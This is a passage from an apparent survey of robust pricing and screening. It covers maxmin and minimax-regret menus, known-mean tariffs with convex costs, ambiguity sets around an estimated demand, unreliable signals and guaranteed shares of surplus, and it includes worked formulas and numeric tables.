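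The uniform distribution has mean absolute deviation d = 1/4, which gives a guarantee of 0.125. Knowing the variance instead gives only 0.107, so the mean absolute deviation is the more useful statistic for a market like this. But this advantage depends on the upper bound. Without one, the price is always below the mean k, at k − √(dk/2).

### The share of the best possible revenue

A low guarantee is less worrying if even a seller who knew the worst distribution would earn little from it. *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (Giannakopoulos, Poças and Tsigonias-Dimitriadis, 2019) therefore compares a menu's revenue with the most that a seller who knew the distribution could earn. The seller in the model knows the mean and a cap on the standard deviation, and values have no upper bound. The comparison depends on r, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

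They find the exact answer for a single price. The best price is kρ/(2ρ − 1), where ρ is the factor by which the informed seller does better in the worst case and solves (ρ − 1)³/(2ρ − 1)² = r². So ρ grows roughly as 1 + 4r². This price is higher than the one that maximises guaranteed revenue. With a variance of 1/12, it is 0.299 instead of 0.238.

For random prices, they use the mean-and-variance schedule above, which guarantees τ. The informed seller cannot earn more than the mean, so she earns at most k/τ times as much, a factor that grows only logarithmically in r². They also prove that no random price can guarantee a factor below 1 + ln(1 + r²).

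| Standard deviation divided by the mean | Best single price earns at least | Random schedule earns at least | No random price can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 61% | 96% |
| 0.58 | 33% | 38% | 78% |
| 1 | 17% | 28% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 11% | 18% |

The random schedule appears to do worse than the single price when buyers are similar only because the proof compares it with the whole surplus, which even the informed seller usually cannot collect. The gap between the last two columns is wide at moderate dispersion, so the bounds are most informative about very dispersed markets, where randomising clearly matters.

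An assumption about the shape of the distribution can replace the variance. Giannakopoulos and colleagues cite Azar and Micali's result that if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, as the uniform and exponential distributions do, a seller who charges the mean earns at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the best possible revenue. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (2025) also judges single prices by the share of the best possible revenue they guarantee, and allows the seller's information to be the average of almost any function that measures dispersion.

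With several goods whose values may be related in any way, Giannakopoulos and colleagues recommend selling each good separately, as in the known-mean case. But if the seller knows that the values are independent, she should sell the goods as one bundle, because high and low values partly cancel out. The ratio of the bundle's standard deviation to its mean falls inversely with the square root of the number of goods. When each good's value has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, the schedule guarantees 38 percent of the surplus on one good, 62 percent on a bundle of ten and 80 percent on a bundle of a hundred.

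### Minimising regret with moment information

For the indivisible good, the regret and maxmin rules choose the same schedule whenever the seller knows the mean exactly, even if the seller also knows the variance or higher moments. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2024) study the regret rule for sellers with moment information in *Minimax Regret Robust Screening with Moment Information*, but for this good the choice between the two rules can matter only when the mean is uncertain.

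Suppose the seller knows that values lie in [0,1] and that the mean is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A seller who maximises her guarantee prepares for a mean of 0.4 and draws prices from 0.132 upwards. Under the regret rule, she prepares for a mean of 0.6 instead, because the more buyers are willing to pay, the more she stands to miss, and her prices start at 0.253. (The regret rule uses the highest possible mean as long as it is below 0.736, the mean at which regret peaks.)

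If the mean is 0.4, the cautious schedule guarantees 0.132 and the regret schedule 0.107. If the mean is 0.6, the largest regret is 0.369 under the cautious schedule and 0.347 under the regret schedule. These differences are small, but the prices differ substantially, and a buyer with a value of 0.2 can buy under one schedule but never under the other.

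## How does the schedule change when larger quantities cost more to supply?

The schedules for a known mean, variance or longer list of moments all assume an indivisible good that costs nothing to supply. The seller there is limited because the probabilities of all her prices must add up to 1. If the good is divisible and supplying q units costs q²/2, she can supply any quantity, but each additional unit costs more than the last, and beyond the efficient quantity it costs more than the buyer would pay. Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2015) solved the known-mean problem for such goods in *Robust Mechanisms*, and Carrasco, Farinha Luz, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) published a revised version under the same title.

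### Quantities that keep profit on a straight line

As with the free good, a seller who knows the average value wants her profit from each buyer to rise in a straight line with the buyer's value. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, attribute this linearity to the known mean. Profit is not linear under their menu, which maximises a ratio. Let ξ be the slope of the line and a the lowest value the seller serves. She earns ξ(v − a) from a buyer with value v above a and nothing from anyone below. Her guaranteed average profit is ξ(k − a), the height of the line at the known mean k.

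Costs change the quantities that produce such a line. If a buyer's value rises slightly above v, he takes a little more, and the seller's margin on each additional unit is v − q(v). Her profit therefore rises at the rate (v − q(v))q′(v), and setting this equal to the slope gives

(v − q(v)) q′(v) = ξ.

When the good was free to supply, the seller's margin on an additional unit was v, so the quantity rose at the rate ξ/v. Now the margin is v − q, which shrinks as the quantity approaches the efficient quantity v, so the quantity has to rise faster to keep profit linear in v.

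The equation is easier to solve backwards, for the value v(q) of the buyer who takes quantity q. Then dv/dq = (v − q)/ξ, and every solution has the form v = q + ξ + Ce^(q/ξ) for some constant C. The lowest value served is a = ξ + C, and for a given slope the seller wants it as low as possible. If she starts too low, the quantity catches up with the efficient quantity before v reaches 1, and from there any further increase would lower her profit. The lowest start that works is the one where the two meet exactly at v = 1. Hence

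v(q) = q + ξ(1 − e^((q−1)/ξ)) and a = ξ(1 − e^(−1/ξ)).

A steeper line again means leaving out more buyers at the bottom. The guarantee ξ(k − a) is largest when its derivative with respect to ξ is zero, which happens when

2ξ(1 − e^(−1/ξ)) − e^(−1/ξ) = k.

For a mean of 1/2, ξ is about 0.269 and the lowest value served is about 0.262. The guarantee is 0.269 × (0.5 − 0.262), or about 0.064.

An ordinary seller compares marginal revenue with marginal cost at each value and accepts whatever profit results. Here the seller first chooses how much profit to make from each buyer, then works out the quantities that produce it. Carrasco and colleagues suggested in their 2012 slides that this gives a rational explanation for decisions based on payoff levels instead of margins.

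### The distribution that makes these quantities optimal

To prove that no other menu guarantees more, nature needs a distribution with mean k under which the seller would choose exactly these quantities. A seller who knows the distribution sets the virtual value equal to marginal cost, so v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) must equal q(v). Rearranged, this fixes the hazard rate, the density at v as a proportion of the buyers with values of at least v:

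f(v)/(1 − F(v)) = 1/(v − q(v)).

By the seller's own equation, 1/(v − q) equals q′/ξ. The logarithm of 1 − F therefore falls by 1/ξ for each unit that q rises, and since every buyer has a value of at least a, where q is zero,

1 − F(v) = e^(−q(v)/ξ) for v between a and 1, with the remaining probability e^(−1/ξ) on the value 1.

The mean of this distribution is a plus the area under 1 − F between a and 1. Changing the variable from v to q turns that area into the integral of e^(−q/ξ) − e^(−1/ξ) over q from 0 to 1, which is ξ(1 − e^(−1/ξ)) − e^(−1/ξ). Adding a gives the left-hand side of the equation for ξ, so the slope that maximises the guarantee also gives nature's distribution the right mean. (The 2015 version omits a from the sum and reverses a sign. As printed, its equation would put the lowest value served at 0.65 for a mean of 1/2, above the average buyer. The 2019 version has the correct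 sum.)

With a mean of 1/2, the worst-case distribution has a median value of 0.442 and 2.4 percent of buyers at value 1, compared with 0.373 and 19 percent for the free good. Extreme values are rarer here because the surplus from a buyer is v²/2, so one buyer at 1 creates as much surplus as four at 1/2. Surplus would be smallest if every buyer had the mean value, but a seller who knew this could collect all of it. The worst-case distribution therefore keeps some spread in values. The available surplus averages 0.145, and the seller collects 44 percent of it.

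### The tariff and what it earns

Since v(q) is also the marginal price, adding it up gives the tariff

T(q) = q²/2 + ξq − ξ²(e^((q−1)/ξ) − e^(−1/ξ)).

The marginal price is the marginal cost q plus a margin. The margin starts at 0.262, is still 0.227 at half a unit, and then drops to zero at one unit. On the best menu for uniformly distributed values, the margin is (1 − q)/2, which starts at 1/2 and falls steadily.

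| Buyer's value | Quantity, known mean 1/2 | Payment | Profit | Quantity on the best menu for uniform values | Profit on that menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.095 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.118 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.730 | 0.437 | 0.171 | 0.8 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.698 | 0.198 | 1 | 0.250 |

Every quantity has a lower price than on the uniform menu. Half a unit is priced at 0.250 instead of 0.313, and a whole unit at 0.698 instead of 0.750. Buyers with values between 0.262 and 0.786 buy more than they would from the uniform menu, and those with values between 0.786 and 1 buy less.

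If values are uniform, the known-mean menu earns ξ(1 − a)²/2, or about 0.073, compared with 0.083 for a seller who knows the distribution. The seller loses an eighth of her profit, but buyers gain more than she loses, as their average gain rises from 0.042 to 0.072. For other distributions with the same mean, the uniform menu can do far worse. The next table adds the best single-item menu, which offers 0.36 units for 0.129.

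| Distribution of values, mean 1/2 | Known-mean menu | Best menu for uniform values | Best single item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| 98% at 0.49, the rest at 1 | 0.064 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.099 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Nature's distribution | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| Lowest for any distribution with this mean | 0.064 | 0 | 0.014 |

Variety is worth more to the seller here than it was when the good was free to supply. Restricting her to one item lowers her guarantee by 78 percent, whereas restricting her to one price lowered it by 54 percent in the free case. A single item has to suit the lowest-value buyers she serves, so it is far too small for buyers with value 1, who create most of the surplus.

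| Mean value | Slope ξ | Lowest value served | Guarantee | Guarantee with a single item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.262 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
| 0.75 | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.159 | 0.068 |
| 0.9 | 1.023 | 0.638 | 0.268 | 0.169 |

### The upper bound hardly matters

When the mean is low, the slope and the lowest value served are both close to k/2, and the guarantee is close to k²/4. These are the exact answers for a seller who knows no upper bound on values. If values run up to h, the seller's quantity has to meet the efficient quantity at v = h. As h grows, the exponential term vanishes from the solution, leaving q = v − ξ and the tariff

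T(q) = q²/2 + ξq.

The seller charges her cost plus a fixed margin of ξ per unit. She earns ξ(v − ξ) from each buyer she serves, so she guarantees ξ(k − ξ), which is largest at ξ = k/2, where it equals k²/4. The worst-case distribution of values is an exponential starting at k/2, and no menu earns more than k²/4 against it.

For the free good, by contrast, knowing the mean was no help without an upper bound. With increasing marginal cost, a buyer with a very large value M buys nearly M units and pays the margin on each. A share k/M of such buyers therefore brings in about ξk, however large M is.

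For a mean of 1/2, the margin is 1/4 per unit and the guarantee is 0.0625. Knowing that no value exceeds 1 adds only 0.0014. Raising a known bound from 1 to 2 lowered the guarantee from 0.187 to 0.135 for a good that costs nothing to supply, but with convex costs it falls only from 0.064 to 0.063. If values are uniform on [0,1], the fixed-margin tariff earns 0.070, nearly as much as the exact schedule. A seller with a good estimate of the average value but no idea of the highest would therefore lose very little by using the fixed-margin tariff. Bergemann and colleagues find that convex costs help in a similar way under their ratio rule.

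### Other costs and other kinds of type

Carrasco and his co-authors state their result for a much wider class of problems. The buyer's benefit from quantity q is some function u(q, θ) of his type θ, which lies between 0 and 1 and may be any private characteristic. In the pricing example, θ is the value v and u is vq. The surplus is s(q, θ) = u(q, θ) − c(q), and subscripts denote derivatives, so s_q is the surplus from one more unit. The 2015 version imposes these conditions:

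- s_q is positive up to the efficient quantity, and s_qq is negative, so additional units are worth less and less.
- s_qθ is positive, so an additional unit creates more surplus with a higher type.
- The ratio s_qθ/s_q rises with q.
- Supplying nothing creates no surplus, and neither does supplying any quantity to type 0.

The seller's equation becomes q′(θ)·s_q(q(θ), θ) = ξ, with the efficient quantity at θ = 1. The hazard rate of nature's distribution becomes s_qθ/s_q, evaluated at the seller's chosen quantities. The mean of this distribution rises continuously with ξ, so some ξ matches the known mean.

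The condition on the ratio makes the seller's quantities a best reply to nature's distribution. Without it, they would satisfy her first-order condition but might not maximise her profit. In a pricing problem with u = vq, the ratio is 1/(v − c′(q)), which rises with q whenever marginal cost does, so the condition adds no restriction beyond increasing marginal cost. The quadratic example violates the last condition, because supplying q units to a buyer with value 0 creates a surplus of −q²/2, but the derivation does not need that part of the condition.

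The 2019 version allows for types that are not worth serving because even the first unit costs more than they would pay. Let θ₀ be the type above which the efficient quantity is positive. The seller can guarantee a profit only if the known mean exceeds θ₀. Otherwise every buyer might have the average type, and no menu could earn anything. Suppose that supplying q units costs 0.2q + q²/2 rather than q²/2, so that θ₀ is 0.2. With a mean of 1/2, the lowest value served rises from 0.262 to 0.352, and the guarantee falls from 0.064 to 0.023.

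The 2019 version also gives the solution for any cost function when u = vq. If q₁ is the efficient quantity for a buyer with value 1,

v(q) = e^((q−q₁)/ξ) + (1/ξ) ∫ e^(−(x−q)/ξ) c′(x) dx, with x running from q to q₁.

The marginal price of a unit is thus a weighted average of the marginal costs of the units after it. The weights decline exponentially with distance, with an average distance of ξ, and any weight that would fall beyond q₁ is placed on the highest value, 1. A seller whose marginal cost rises steeply at some quantity therefore starts raising her marginal prices before that quantity. If the good is free to supply up to a capacity of one unit, only the term for the highest value is left, and q = 1 + ξ ln v, which is the earlier schedule for an indivisible good.

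According to the 2015 version, repeating the one-period menu and selling several goods separately remain optimal when supply is costly.

### Who gets nothing and who gets too little

Buyers with values between 0 and a get nothing, although supplying them a little would be efficient. Carrasco and colleagues point out that this happens however much surplus the first unit creates, whereas a seller who knows the distribution may serve everyone if that surplus is large enough. They explain that refusing low types forces nature, which has to respect the average, to put more weight on higher ones. Serving low types also has a direct cost, because a lower starting price in the tariff leaves more surplus to every buyer above it, so the profit line has to be flatter.

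The 2019 version contrasts the robust menu with standard theory more cautiously. It notes in a footnote that the robust menu is also the best menu for some known distribution, and that a standard menu may or may not exclude buyers whom it would be efficient to serve. In the example, a seller who believes that values are uniform excludes everyone with a value below 1/2, far more than the 26 percent that the robust menu would exclude under the same distribution. So the robust menu excludes low types, but not necessarily more of them than a standard menu would.

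As on a standard menu, the top type gets the efficient quantity. Every other buyer served gets less than the efficient quantity, and the size of the distortion is s_q, the surplus one more unit would create. In the quadratic case, s_q = v − q, which falls from 0.262 at the lowest value served to zero at the top.

Distortions shrink as the type rises if

s_qq + s_qθ·s_q/ξ < 0

at every quantity on the menu. For the cost q²/2, the condition reduces to v − q < ξ, which always holds. For other cost functions, it requires the curvature of cost at q to exceed a weighted average of its curvature at larger quantities. It can fail if marginal cost climbs gently at first and steeply later. With a marginal cost of 0.1q + 0.9q² and a mean of about 0.23, the distortion grows from 0.089 at the lowest value served to about 0.25 for buyers who take two thirds of a unit, and only then declines. The 2019 version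 proves that the condition holds whenever the mean is high enough.

The 2015 version describes the distortions as larger, in a particular sense, than those of standard menus. Compared with the uniform menu, this is true only for buyers near the top. A buyer with value 0.99 gets 0.923 units from the robust menu and 0.98 from the uniform one. The difference arises because nature puts a group of buyers at exactly 1, and each additional unit for a buyer just below 1 would let that group pay less. Buyers further down do better under the robust menu.

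### Regulation, insurance and taxation

The general model also covers a regulator who pays a firm to do a job without knowing how efficient it is, as in Laffont and Tirole's 1986 theory of regulation, where effort lowers the firm's costs. Where a seller would exclude low types, the regulator gives the least efficient firms a cost-plus contract, which reimburses whatever they spend and so gives them no reason to economise. Carrasco and colleagues derive this result from the 2015 model. More efficient firms keep part of any saving, and only the most efficient has the full incentive of a fixed price. The menu is much simpler if the regulator instead does not know how costly it is for firms to cut costs. As Bergemann and colleagues recount, Daniel Garrett showed in 2014 that such a regulator should offer just two contracts, a fixed price and full reimbursement. William Rogerson had found that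 this pair achieves three quarters of the gain from the best full menu when costs are uniformly distributed and the cost of effort is quadratic.

In the insurance application, the quantity is the share of a loss that the insurer covers, up to full cover, and the lowest types get no cover. In the tax application, the least productive workers all receive the same allocation, and efficiency at the top implies a marginal tax rate of zero for the most productive. Vairo (2025) also designs taxes for the worst case, but for workers with risky incomes, and finds that the best schedule has marginal rates that never fall as income rises and are strictly positive at the top. The zero top rate therefore depends on what the planner is unsure about, and a planner who knew average productivity but also worried about income risk could not rely on it.

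## How should a seller price who has an estimate of demand but does not fully trust it?

Many sellers have an estimate of the whole distribution of buyers' values, rather than only a range or a few moments, but they doubt it because it is old or comes from other customers. In *Robust Monopoly Pricing* (2011), Bergemann and Schlag treat the estimate as a model distribution, F₀, and take the ambiguity set to be every distribution close to it.

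### What an error of size ε allows

Ball and Kattwinkel identify the measure of closeness as the Prokhorov distance, and Li, Lu and Ye (2019), in *Revenue Maximization with Imprecise Distribution*, give its formula. Let F(S) be the share of buyers whose values lie in a set S, and let S^ε contain every value within ε of S. Then F is within ε of F₀ if

F₀(S) ≤ F(S^ε) + ε for every set S.

Equivalently, one can pair each buyer in the model with an actual buyer so that the two values differ by at most ε in all but a share ε of the pairs. With ε = 0.05 and values in [0,1], 5 percent of buyers may have any value at all, and the rest may value the good at 0.05 less than the model predicts. Because ε limits both a difference in values and a share of buyers, its meaning depends on the scale on which the seller measures values.

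### Maximising the guarantee lowers the price

Payments on a menu never fall as values rise, so the seller's worst case is that values are as low as possible, whatever menu she offers. Taking S to be all values of at least p + ε shows that the share of buyers who accept a price p is at least 1 − F₀(p + ε) − ε. A single distribution reaches this minimum at every price. It is obtained from F₀ by moving the highest-value share ε of buyers to 0 and lowering everyone else's value by ε.

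The same distribution of buyers' values is the worst case for every menu, so a menu's guaranteed profit is its profit under that distribution. The seller faces the standard pricing problem with a more pessimistic estimate of demand, so a single price is optimal.

If the seller's model has buyers' values uniform on [0,1], the worst-case share of buyers who purchase at price p is 1 − p − 2ε. Worst-case revenue, p(1 − 2ε − p), is largest at p = 1/2 − ε, where it equals (1/2 − ε)². With ε = 0.05, the seller charges 0.45 and guarantees 0.2025, compared with 0.200 at a price of 1/2. If the model is right, she earns 0.2475 instead of 0.25. For any ε in this example, the lower price adds ε² to the guarantee and reduces revenue by ε² if the model is right. The possible error lowers the guarantee by about ε, so adjusting the price recovers very little of the loss.

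Li and colleagues describe the worst distribution as only moving a share ε of buyers from the highest value to the lowest, but their formula also allows every value to fall by ε. Without that shift, the price would be 0.475. *Screening with Limited Information* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2021) calls the distance in the 2011 paper the Lévy metric, which compares only the shares of buyers above each price. The worst distribution, and therefore the maxmin price, is the same under either distance.

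The argument also covers the divisible good with cost q²/2, as long as no buyer gets more than the efficient quantity, because under that condition the seller's profit rises with the buyer's value. The tariff changes from q/2 + q²/4 to (1/2 − ε)q + q²/4. With ε = 0.05, the new tariff guarantees an expected profit of 0.0608, compared with 0.0587 for the original.

### Minimising regret spreads the prices out

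Regret is again the buyer's value minus his payment, so a single price causes the most regret with buyers whose values are just below it or at the top of the range. Raising most values therefore increases regret, but so does lowering values just above the price to just below it. Because the values to lower depend on the price, no single distribution is worst for every price.

The uniform model has an exact solution if values cannot exceed 1. Nature moves the lowest-value share ε of buyers to 1, where they cause a lot of regret. It can then shift every other value by up to ε in either direction, so the revenue at price p can be anything from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p + 2ε). Nature keeps revenue at exactly 1/4, the highest the model allows, at every price where this is possible. Those prices run from a to b, where

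a = 1/2 + ε − √(ε + ε²) and b = 1/2 + ε + √(ε + ε²).

The seller responds by drawing her price with density 1/p between a and b, which keeps regret constant, as in the schedule for a known range. These prices have a total probability of ln(b/a), which is less than 1, and she charges 1/2 with the remaining probability. Nature cannot exploit this concentration at 1/2, because it has already reduced sales at that price as far as it can without bringing back the buyers it moved to the top.

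| Error ε | Maxmin price | Guaranteed profit | Regret-minimising prices | Probability of exactly 1/2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.410 to 0.610 | 60% | 0.267 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.321 to 0.779 | 11% | 0.315 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.323 to 0.877 | 0 | 0.347 |
| 0.184 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.368 to 1 | 0 | 0.368 |

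The concentration at 1/2 disappears when ε reaches about 0.064. As ε increases further, the lowest price is (1 + 2ε)/(1 + e) and the highest is e times as large. At ε = 1/(2e), or about 0.184, the prices are the same as for a seller who knows only that values lie in [0,1], so a less accurate estimate does not help a seller who minimises regret.

The regret-minimising price range widens quickly at first as the error grows. An error of 0.01 lowers the maxmin price by 0.01 but moves the ends of the range by about 0.1, because revenue is nearly flat around its peak. At a price p, the model's revenue is (p − 1/2)² below 1/4, so small changes in demand can make a wide range of prices equally good. A model with a sharper peak would give a narrower range. The abstract of a 2005 version of Bergemann and Schlag's *Robust Monopoly Pricing* similarly attributes the policy's responsiveness to the curvature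 of the profit function.

| Policy, uniform model, ε = 0.05 | Profit if the model is right | Lowest profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.340 |
| Price of 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.2025 | 0.3425 |
| Regret-minimising random price | 0.234 | 0.183 | 0.315 |

In this example, a price of 1/2 is best under the seller's model and also minimises the largest regret among single prices, so a seller who minimises regret without randomising should charge it. Randomising lowers her largest regret by 0.025 but loses her 0.016 if the model is right, six times the loss from the maxmin price.

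The maxmin and minimax-regret criteria protect against different mistakes. Hartline explains that a maxmin seller focuses on cases in which there is little to gain, while a seller who minimises regret focuses on cases in which there is much to lose. If buyers value the good more than expected, regret rises but the maxmin guarantee does not fall.

### Two abstracts that seem to disagree

In the abstract of a working-paper version of *Robust Monopoly Pricing*, Bergemann and Schlag stress that the seller sets a single price under maxmin but a random one under regret, and they say that the seller responds differently to more uncertainty under the two criteria. In the published abstract, they stress that under both criteria the price is lower than without uncertainty and every buyer whose value is below the old price gets a larger information rent.

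The statements about the form of the policy and about buyers' rents are compatible. In the uniform example with ε = 0.05, a buyer with a value just below 1/2 gains nothing if the seller fully trusts the estimate. He gains 0.050 under the maxmin price and 0.043 on average under the random price.

The example only partly supports the claim that the price is lower under either criterion. The regret-minimising seller charges less than 1/2 with probability 0.44 and more than 1/2 with the same probability, and her average price is 0.515. A buyer with value 1 therefore gains 0.485 on average, slightly less than the 0.5 from a price of 1/2. For a uniform model, the claim holds for the lowest price she might charge, but not for the average.

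### When the average error is limited

The Prokhorov distance lets nature shift each buyer's value by ε, while the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance limits the average shift across all buyers. Under the earth mover's distance, nature can leave most values unchanged and concentrate the changes on buyers whose values are just above the price. The worst distribution therefore depends on the price, and no single distribution is worst for every menu. Li and colleagues find that the maxmin seller should randomise, so that a buyer whose value v lies between two prices a and b gets the good with probability ln(v/a)/ln(b/a).

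Suppose the seller estimates that buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the average error in those values is at most 0.01. With a single price p, the worst case is that the 14 percent of buyers estimated to be just above p have values just below it. The best single price is 0.429, which guarantees expected revenue of 0.184 per buyer. A random price between 0.346 and 0.654 guarantees 0.226.

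Chen and colleagues show that for any convex ambiguity set, the best menu's guarantee equals the worst-case revenue of a seller who sees the distribution before posting a single price. In this example, randomising therefore raises the guarantee by 0.042, the same amount by which learning the distribution would raise the worst-case revenue of a seller who must post one price.

Ball and Kattwinkel favour the Wasserstein distance because some guarantees over Prokhorov neighbourhoods fail badly when the error is slightly larger than the seller allowed for. Suppose the model puts every buyer's value at 0.5, as a seller might conclude from a few identical past sales. With an allowed error of ε = 0.05, the maxmin price is 0.45 and the guaranteed profit is 0.4275. If every buyer's value turns out to be 0.449, she earns nothing. This is a problem for models with lumps of buyers at particular values,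 but not for the uniform model, where a slightly larger error lowers profit only slightly.

Whichever distance the seller uses, it is hard to choose the size of the error. Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, instead ask her to name a profit target under her estimate. She then chooses the menu with the smallest k such that, under any distribution, expected profit falls short of the target by at most k times that distribution's Wasserstein distance from the estimate. In the uniform example, a target of 0.242 gives the same random prices between 0.346 and 0.654, with k about 1.57.

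Ma and colleagues prove that the target approach and the usual approach produce the same menu when the target and the error size are set to corresponding values. The seller therefore still has to make a judgement, though a manager may find it easier to say that she would give up 3 percent of her expected profit than to estimate the error in a distribution. In the paper's simulations, the target approach earns more when true values are concentrated at the low end or when plentiful data make the error small, and the usual approach does better otherwise.

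### Which kind of error to insure against

A seller who cuts her price to guard against lower values earns less if values have not fallen. Feng (2026), in *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing*, measures this trade-off for a seller who knows the exact values of many past buyers. The measure is regret, which is how much less she earns than she would at the best price for the true distribution.

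Under the narrower kind of error, known as the Kolmogorov distance, the estimated share of buyers whose values are above any given price is wrong by at most ε. Charging the price that would have been best in the past then has regret of at most about 2ε in large samples. The same price can do much worse under the Wasserstein distance, because a small fall in values can leave many buyers unwilling to pay it.

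In an example adapted from Feng's, 40 percent of past buyers had value 0.5 and 60 percent had value 1, so the best price was 1. Future buyers may have the same values, or the values of a fifth of all buyers may have fallen from 1 to 0.95, which lowers the average by only 0.01. Cutting the price to 0.95 loses 0.03 in revenue per buyer if values have not changed and gains 0.17 if they have fallen. The past data are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help the seller choose.

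Feng's main result describes a tradeoff between regret under Wasserstein errors and regret under Kolmogorov errors as ε becomes small. The best possible Wasserstein regret is of order √ε, but to achieve it the seller must accept a Kolmogorov regret of the same order, instead of 2ε. If she allows a smaller Kolmogorov regret b, the Wasserstein regret is of order ε/b, until b is so small that cutting the price no longer improves the rate. The result requires data on what each buyer would have paid, and it requires that future buyers' values not be too concentrated in any short interval.

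### A signal that may be worthless

A seller may also have a prediction about the individual buyer, for example from his browsing history. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) studies a seller who knows the distribution F of buyers' values and privately sees a signal s. The signal either equals the buyer's value or is an independent draw from F, which tells her nothing about him. The buyer knows which of the two it is, though he cannot see the signal, but the seller does not.

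A mechanism is C-consistent if it earns at least Cv from a buyer with value v when the seller's signal s is accurate. It is R-robust if it earns at least a share R of the best revenue possible without a signal when the signal is worthless. The seller can reach any pair with C + R = 1 by charging s with probability C and the best price without a signal otherwise.

The seller can do better by hiding the signal. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1]. She sets the price equal to s and asks the buyer to commit before he sees it. If the signal is accurate, he knows that the price equals his value and is willing to buy, so she collects his full value. If the signal is worthless, he expects to pay 1/2 and buys only if his value is at least 1/2, which earns her 1/4, the same as the best single price. Both C and R therefore equal 1. Tang and colleagues extend this result to every distribution whose mean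 is no higher than its best single price.

For an arbitrary distribution, the highest robustness compatible with consistency C is

R\*(C) = the lowest value, over all β > 0, of (1 + β) − C(β + β²) ln(1 + 1/β).

| Consistency C | Robustness with a hidden signal | Robustness with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.968 | 0.5 |
| 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 | 0.749 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row's mechanism, the seller sets a hidden price equal to the best price that is no lower than the signal s, and lets the buyer guess s. If the buyer guesses correctly, the price drops to s. A buyer who knows that the signal is accurate guesses his own value and pays it. If the signal is worthless, he has almost no chance of guessing it and faces the hidden price.

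Let q\* be the share of buyers who would accept the best single price. With probability 1 − q\*, the worthless signal is below that price and the seller charges the best price. Otherwise she charges more and still earns at least half of the best revenue on average. Her robustness is therefore at least 1 − q\*/2, which is never below 1/2.

These guarantees depend heavily on the buyer knowing whether the signal is accurate. The scheme for uniform values also requires the buyer to commit before knowing the price. If the signal is worthless, a buyer with value 0.6 pays more than 0.6 in 40 percent of cases, so the scheme would fail wherever customers can return the good or refuse to pay. The model also leaves out predictions that are roughly right, which are the most common kind.

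## What can be guaranteed as a share of the available surplus, with no moment assumed?

A seller launching a new kind of product may have no estimate of demand and not know whether buyers would pay 5 or 500 for it. She cannot guarantee any particular sum, because every buyer might have a value close to zero. She can still use the ratio rule to try to guarantee a share of whatever surplus is available.

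Eren and Maglaras (2008) argue in *Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information* that a ratio distinguishes bad market conditions from bad decisions. If all buyers have low values, even a fully informed seller would earn little, so a low profit does not count against the menu.

The worst case is again that all buyers have the same value. A menu that earns at least a share β of the surplus at every value also earns at least β of the average surplus under any distribution. If it earns less than β at some value, it falls short of β when every buyer has that value.

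### One indivisible good

Suppose the good is indivisible and free to supply, and values lie between 1 and h. The surplus from a buyer is then his value v, so the seller wants payments of T(v) = βv with β as large as possible. She collects β from a buyer with value 1 by charging a price of 1 with probability β. For payments to rise at the rate β after that, the price density has to be β/p. The total probability is β + β ln h, which must equal 1, so

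β = 1/(1 + ln h).

Hartline and Roughgarden (2014), in *Optimal Platform Design*, prove that no menu guarantees a larger share of the surplus than 1/(1 + ln h). Against the equal-revenue distribution on values from 1 to h, every price in that range earns 1, while the average value is 1 + ln h. Their example is an auction house that offers all its clients one selling mechanism, when each client could instead pay a consultant to design the best one for its own market. With h = 10, the guaranteed share is 30 percent, so the house is sure to attract every client only if the consultant's fee is at least 70 percent of the revenue.

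With h = 10, the seller charges 1 with probability 0.303 and otherwise draws a price between 1 and 10. She collects an average of 0.91 from a buyer with value 3, who would pay nothing under the regret schedule for the same range. She collects an average of 3.03 from a buyer with value 10, compared with 6.32 under the regret schedule.

A single price of 1 guarantees only 10 percent, and any higher price guarantees nothing. Charging 1 with probability 0.59 and 3.16 with probability 0.41 guarantees 19 percent. Four well-chosen prices guarantee 24 percent and ten guarantee 28 percent. Eren and Maglaras, who work with a finite list of prices, interpret these probabilities as shares of the selling season. The seller starts at a high price and cuts it in steps, keeping each price for its share of the season. This works only if customers do not wait for the cuts. They also find that observing demand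 at a few prices raises the guarantee considerably.

The guaranteed share falls slowly toward zero as the range widens. It is 18 percent at h = 100 and 7 percent at h = 1,000,000. If values can be arbitrarily close to zero, as in the running case with values in [0,1], no menu for the indivisible good guarantees any positive share.

*The effectiveness of English auctions* (Neeman, 2003) shows that a seller's share of the surplus can be small even when she knows the distribution and posts the best price for it. Her lowest possible share depends on the ratio of the average value to the highest possible value. It is 65 percent when this ratio is 0.9, 37 percent when it is 0.5 and 20 percent when it is 0.1, and it tends to zero with the ratio. These shares equal the guarantees of the known-mean schedule divided by the mean. Neeman also derives the best single price for a seller who knows only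 the mean and the top value, twelve years before Kos and Messner's paper. With the top value set to 1 and a mean of k, this price is 1 − √(1 − k).

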